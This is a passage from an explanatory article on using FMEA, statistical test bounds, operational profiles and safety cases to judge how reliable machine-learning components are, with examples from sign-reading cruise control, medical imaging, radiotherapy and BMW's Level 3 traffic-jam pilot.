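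ETSI warns that a single wrong answer does not prove a fault, because a learned component always has some natural error rate. Testers therefore need many trials. The 150 images from a five-second approach count as roughly one trial, because errors in consecutive frames tend to occur together.

The team can reduce masking by recording the network's output in every vehicle test and counting a misread sign as a component failure even when the car behaved correctly. The team should also repeat some runs with the map disconnected and no vehicle ahead. The European approval test does something similar by using signs that are not in the map.

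A function-based FMEA is well suited to planning these runs because the team can follow the failure chain from the network to the brakes and ask whether each function along the way could correct or hide a wrong speed limit. A list of model weaknesses would not lead the team to the map or the lorry. The chain does not help the team choose which signs to show the camera, so they still need the catalogues, the altered pictures and the searches.

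## How much trust the analysis and its tests justify

If the cruise-control team has filled in every row of its FMEA and the car has passed every planned test, the team has shown that it looked for failures systematically and that the car coped with the conditions the team chose. An assessor will also want to know how often the car will misread signs on the road. The occurrence ratings are the only figures in the FMEA relevant to this.

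### Rating a model that nobody has measured

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* gives illustrative ratings for a learned model that analyses scans, for example by marking tumours, before physicians decide on treatment. An occurrence rating of 1 means a failure happens in fewer than 0.01 percent of cases, and a 10 means it happens in more than 5 percent. A detection rating of 10 means more than 20 percent of failures go unnoticed.

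| Cause of a faulty prediction | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Non-robust model | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Clinics usually know little about how a vendor's model works internally, so the researchers cautiously assume that it lacks robustness. They still rate occurrence at only 3, because they expect no attacks and think that ordinary variation between scans will not strain the model much. A robustness test should check that second belief, so the occurrence rating is less cautious than the other two.

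The ratings are also hard to reconcile between steps. In the step where physicians interpret the scan, a faulty output from the model appears as a cause with an occurrence rating of 6, higher than the rating of any cause in the model's own table. Several causes together can make an event more frequent, but a team would need the underlying frequencies to combine them, because ranks can't be added.

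The researchers argue that a clinic can use even an unreliable model safely if the physicians catch its errors. In that case the team may lower the detection rating. Lowering it from 10 to 2 would reduce the RPN from 240 to 48 without any change to the model. The reduction would be based on confidence in the physicians, which the clinic could test by inserting known errors into the model's output and counting how many the physicians notice.

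*Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices* (Ranjith, 2026) recommends basing occurrence ratings on validation data, so that 94 percent accuracy means a failure rate of about 6 percent. It also recommends considering real-world performance and how often each scenario arises. On the hospital scale, a 6 percent failure rate is rated 10. In one of the paper's examples, a model's accuracy falls from 94 to 87 percent over six months. Its error rate more than doubles, from 6 to 13 percent, but its occurrence rating stays at 10.

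Reading occurrence from accuracy works only if the validation data match the cases the model will see in use. Suppose half the validation scans contain a tumour, and the model misses 10 percent of tumours and raises a false alarm on 2 percent of healthy scans. Its error rate is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

In a screening programme where one scan in 100 contains a tumour, the same model has an error rate of

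0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 2% ≈ 2.1%.

The model misses a tumour, the more dangerous error, in only 0.1 percent of all scans, but it misses 10 percent of the patients who have one. The team could defend 6, 2.1, 0.1 or 10 percent as the occurrence, depending on what it counts. It therefore has to name the failure mode and say whether the rate is per scan or per patient with a tumour. A different scanner could also change the 10 and 2 percent error rates, and the validation data would not show the change.

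### Two teams, two lists

In 2009, two teams from teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust each carried out an FMEA of how staff use two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They described much the same process. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Together they found 83 different failures, so each team missed at least 33. Their ratings also differed markedly, which led to different priorities.

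*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared the two analyses with three years of incident reports from the trust. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses. An omitted dose counts as "no function", the first entry in the car industry handbook's list of failure types, so a team working through that list would have been prompted to consider it.

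The teams expected most of the failures to recur at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Both figures are estimates. Staff may not report every incident, and Shebl and colleagues suspect that the teams, who had to imagine the failures, sometimes assumed the worst about their effects.

Individual raters disagree widely too. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, from a British radiotherapy centre, reports that ratings for 17 of 34 failure modes varied by more than five points on at least one scale before the team met to agree on them. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, the highest RPN from any one rater in a group was 320, but the highest after averaging was 207. With occurrence and detection both at 8, raising severity by a single point, from 3 to 4, lifts the RPN from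 192 to 256.

Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, reviewed 62 hazard analyses, most of them FMEAs, and warn against comparing RPNs between hospitals. They also report that many of the studies defend the method on the grounds that the ranking mainly serves to compare failures qualitatively. On this view, a disputed number does little harm if it leads the team to discuss the failure. This is a reasonable answer to the disagreement over ratings, but it doesn't help with failures the team never lists.

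*Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026) defends the newer action priority. Nine physicists from different cancer centres in Ontario scored 63 failure modes, discussed the largest differences and kept separate scores where they still disagreed. The researchers combined the scores in three ways and counted how many failure modes each method selected as high-risk.

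| How they combined the nine scores | Action priority high or medium | Top quarter by RPN, or severity of at least 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of each rating | 8 | 24 |
| Highest of each rating | 38 | 30 |
| Lowest occurrence, highest severity, average detection | 7 | 30 |

Rangel and colleagues conclude that action priority appeared less affected by differences in scoring. These counts suggest the opposite, since action priority selected between 7 and 38 failure modes and the RPN method between 24 and 30. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the top quarter of 63 failure modes always contains about 16, whatever the scores. The study's practical evidence for action priority is stronger. The RPN method took more than twice as long, and adding failure modes to the list could change which of the existing ones it selected.

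All these analyses concern hospital procedures, in which people carry out many of the steps. Two teams of car engineers who started from the same system model might produce more similar lists, particularly if both used the eight failure types, but Campean and colleagues have not tested this.

These studies also don't measure whether an FMEA changes anyone's trust in the finished system. Shebl and colleagues checked the lists against incidents, and Rangel and colleagues compared two ways of ranking. Ranjith writes that rigorous risk management earns clinical trust, but gives no data. Researchers could test this by giving assessors the development records of several networks with known failure rates, including the FMEA for only half the assessors, and asking all of them to estimate the rates. If trust means justified confidence, the FMEA should make the estimates more accurate, even if the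 assessors then trust some of the networks less.

### What 30,000 signs can show

Test results can put a limit on the failure rate without relying on anyone's rating. Let p be the probability that the network misreads a sign. The probability that it reads n independent signs without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the team can rule out every value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The limit is where

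(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The illustrative test plan allowed the network to read one 30 sign in 10,000 as a higher limit. To support that figure, the team needs to test 30,000 of these signs without such an error. To allow for one error, it has to plan for about 47,000. If it retrains the network to fix an error, it must start counting again.

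The rule requires trials that are independent and come from real use, with rain, dusk and worn signs in the proportions that customers encounter. A team that films approaches to 200 signs, with 150 images of each, has 30,000 images but only 200 independent trials. Its bound is 3/200, or 1.5 percent, which is 150 times higher than it would be if every image counted as a trial.

Tests from an FMEA do not meet the second condition, because engineers choose them for being difficult. If the 27 runs of the orthogonal array were a random sample of real driving, passing all of them would show only that the failure rate was below about 10.5 percent. Because they are not a random sample, passing them sets no upper limit on the failure rate in real driving.

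Tests planned from the analysis can find a known weakness much faster than random trials. Suppose the network always misreads a sign when low sun, fading and a dirty lens coincide, and this happens at one sign in 10,000. In 30,000 random trials, the team has a 5 percent chance of never meeting the combination. If the combination is in the test plan, the team will see the failure on the first run. Random trials can expose combinations that nobody thought of, so the team needs both kinds of test.

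### Weighting robustness tests by expected use

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for as many errors as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how reliable a system will be in use. Robustness tests are usually debug tests. The paper's model uses them to estimate reliability by combining them with an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use.

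For each small region of inputs, they work out what share the network gets wrong, whereas the usual robustness test checks only whether it gets any wrong. They then weight these shares by how often inputs from each region are expected in use, to estimate the probability that the network misclassifies a random input. A simplified version of this extends the earlier sum for signs in low and high sun to more conditions. Here is how it might work, with invented figures.

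| Condition | Share of signs in use | Error rate in tests | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Low sun | 8% | 0.5% | 0.040% |
| Rain at night | 1.9% | 1% | 0.019% |
| Tape on the sign | 0.1% | 20% | 0.020% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.088% |

If the team tested equal numbers of signs in each condition and simply counted errors, it would get 5.4 percent, about 60 times the weighted figure. Low sun contributes most to the weighted total, although the network's error rate is far lower in low sun than with tape.

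The result depends on the shares, which are hard to measure for rare conditions. If 0.5 percent of signs had tape on them, the total would nearly double, to about 0.17 percent. Like a coverage score, the total leaves out any condition missing from the team's list. Dong and colleagues applied their method to benchmark images, simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle, among other cases. A road car would need a much larger operational profile.

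### From misread images to crashes

An error rate for signs still does not show how often a car will crash. Salay and colleagues give two sample claims from an earlier template for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The claims are that a car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them. The template does not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

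Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), supplies the missing steps. The top claim sets a limit on crashes caused by misperception. The engineers divide this limit among the dangerous patterns of errors, each tied to a driving scenario. For every pattern, they need limits on how often the scenario arises, how often the errors occur in it and how often a crash follows. They then split the error limit across viewing conditions and finally break it down into error rates for single images, which they can test.

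Suppose a car enters a 30 zone with a pedestrian about to cross once every ten hours. In one case in 10,000, the network misreads the sign for long enough to make the car speed up. The driver or the pedestrian usually reacts in time, so a crash follows in one of 100 such cases. The crash rate per hour is

1/10 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

If the limit for this scenario were ten times stricter, the team could require a misreading rate of one in 100,000, which would take 300,000 error-free trials to support. It could also make the car accelerate more gently, giving the driver longer to react, and then measure how often drivers react in time. ISCaP lets the team compare these options, whereas an accuracy figure for the network helps it assess only the first.

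The steps between the top claim and the test results are deductive, so if all the lower limits hold, the top one does too. But the argument assumes that the engineers have identified every dangerous pattern and that the rest of the car works as designed. Salay and colleagues suggest replacing the second assumption with a failure rate where necessary, for example for the camera. A whole-system FMEA would help with this, because its failure chains already show how a camera fault can reach the brakes.

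### BMW's case for driving with eyes off the road

BMW had to make such an argument for a real product, the Personal Pilot L3, which drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The driver may look away but must take over when asked. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used to develop the system and get it approved by regulators. The examples in the paper use simplified numbers, so they illustrate the method but can't be used to work out the real car's risk.

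In one example, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours, and a collision with it is fatal one time in ten. If the designers allow one death per billion hours from this scenario, the system may fail to avoid the vehicle with a probability of at most

10⁻⁹ / (1/50 × 1/10) = 5 × 10⁻⁷.

Werling and colleagues estimate that about two million successful encounters are needed. They use an average estimate of the failure rate, which is roughly 1/n after n successful encounters. Using a 95 percent bound of 3/n would raise the requirement to six million. Even two million encounters would take 100 million hours of driving, so road tests of the finished car can't provide the evidence.

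They propose using a camera, a radar and a lidar, and braking if at least two of the three detect the obstacle. In a second example, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. With so few misses, the researchers estimate each failure rate as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about

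(1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

Testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many.

This saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose heavy spray blinds all three sensors in one encounter in 10,000. The failure rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the estimate, and there is a 90 percent chance that the 1,000 test encounters include no such case. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis and examine dependence later. In their example, engineers also train the three channels on separate datasets to make simultaneous failures less likely. Engineers can use an FMEA to look for causes of failure that the sensors share, such as spray, a dirty car or a common power supply.

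In the full method, engineers identify the uncertain quantities in the design, such as the distance at which each sensor detects an obstacle, and measure how these vary. A simulation then draws many random combinations of these quantities and traffic situations to estimate the remaining risk. The system must cause fewer injuries than human drivers would, by a safety margin. After release, BMW monitors the cars and can switch the feature off on particular stretches of road.

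The requirement is much easier to meet when the driver is watching the road. For a lane-keeping aid that steers gently, Werling and colleagues give one failure per 1,000 hours as an example of an acceptable rate. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 hours without a failure would support that rate, and ten cars driving eight hours a day could complete those hours in 38 days. A similar rate might be acceptable for the sign-reading cruise control, but only if drivers notice a wrong limit and step in.

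### Which tests to repeat after a change

All this evidence applies to one version of the system. Pan and colleagues argue that it is no longer valid when the model, its data sources or its tools change, and that engineers must document each change and retest the affected parts. Retraining affects the entire network, so the 30,000 trials of the old version give no bound for the new one.

The team can replay the old recordings through the new network if the developers did not use them to train it or to choose between versions. It should compare the results sign by sign as well as in total, because a total can hide new errors that are offset by corrected ones. The hospital researchers recommend that clinics keep their own test set, including corrupted inputs and deliberate attacks, and use it to check the model after every software update. A carmaker that buys its sign reader from a supplier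 could do the same.

In an FMEA, the failure chain shows how far a change reaches. The table applies this to the cruise control as an illustration.

| Change | Rows to review | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | All causes inside the network, and the process FMEA for the new data | All image tests, and closed-loop tests that depend on the network's answers |
| New camera | Camera rows and all network rows | Soiling and distance tests, and image tests with pictures from the new camera |
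| New map supplier | Rows in which the map corrects or contradicts the camera | Vehicle tests with missing and outdated map entries |
| New sign design on the roads | Occurrence ratings, training-data causes and noise factors | Image tests and drives that include the new signs |
| Gentler braking | Rows for late limits and wrong distances | Sign reading at longer range, and closed-loop braking |

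The severity ratings mostly stay the same, because speeding up in a 30 zone is just as dangerous whichever network causes it. Occurrence and detection ratings need review, since the team based them on how the old version behaved.

A new camera affects the network's rows even if the network itself is unchanged. Its images may differ in colour, contrast or noise, so the stored pictures from the old camera may no longer represent the images the network will receive. Changes further down the chain can matter too. If the designers reduce the normal braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s², a car slowing from 100 to 50 km/h needs 193 metres instead of 145. The network then has to recognise signs from 48 metres further away, where they look smaller, and its earlier tests may not have covered that distance.

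The fourth change happens outside the car, with no software update to prompt a retest, so the team has to monitor the cars in use and decide what should trigger an investigation. Ranjith suggests a sustained 5 percent drop in performance. If that means percentage points, a model that starts at 94 percent accuracy can fall to 89 percent before anyone investigates, which raises its error rate from 6 to 11 percent. For a network that starts at 99.9 percent accuracy, the same rule would allow the error rate to reach 51 times its starting level. A limit on the error rate for each dangerous failure mode, such as "30 read as 80", would trigger an investigation much sooner.
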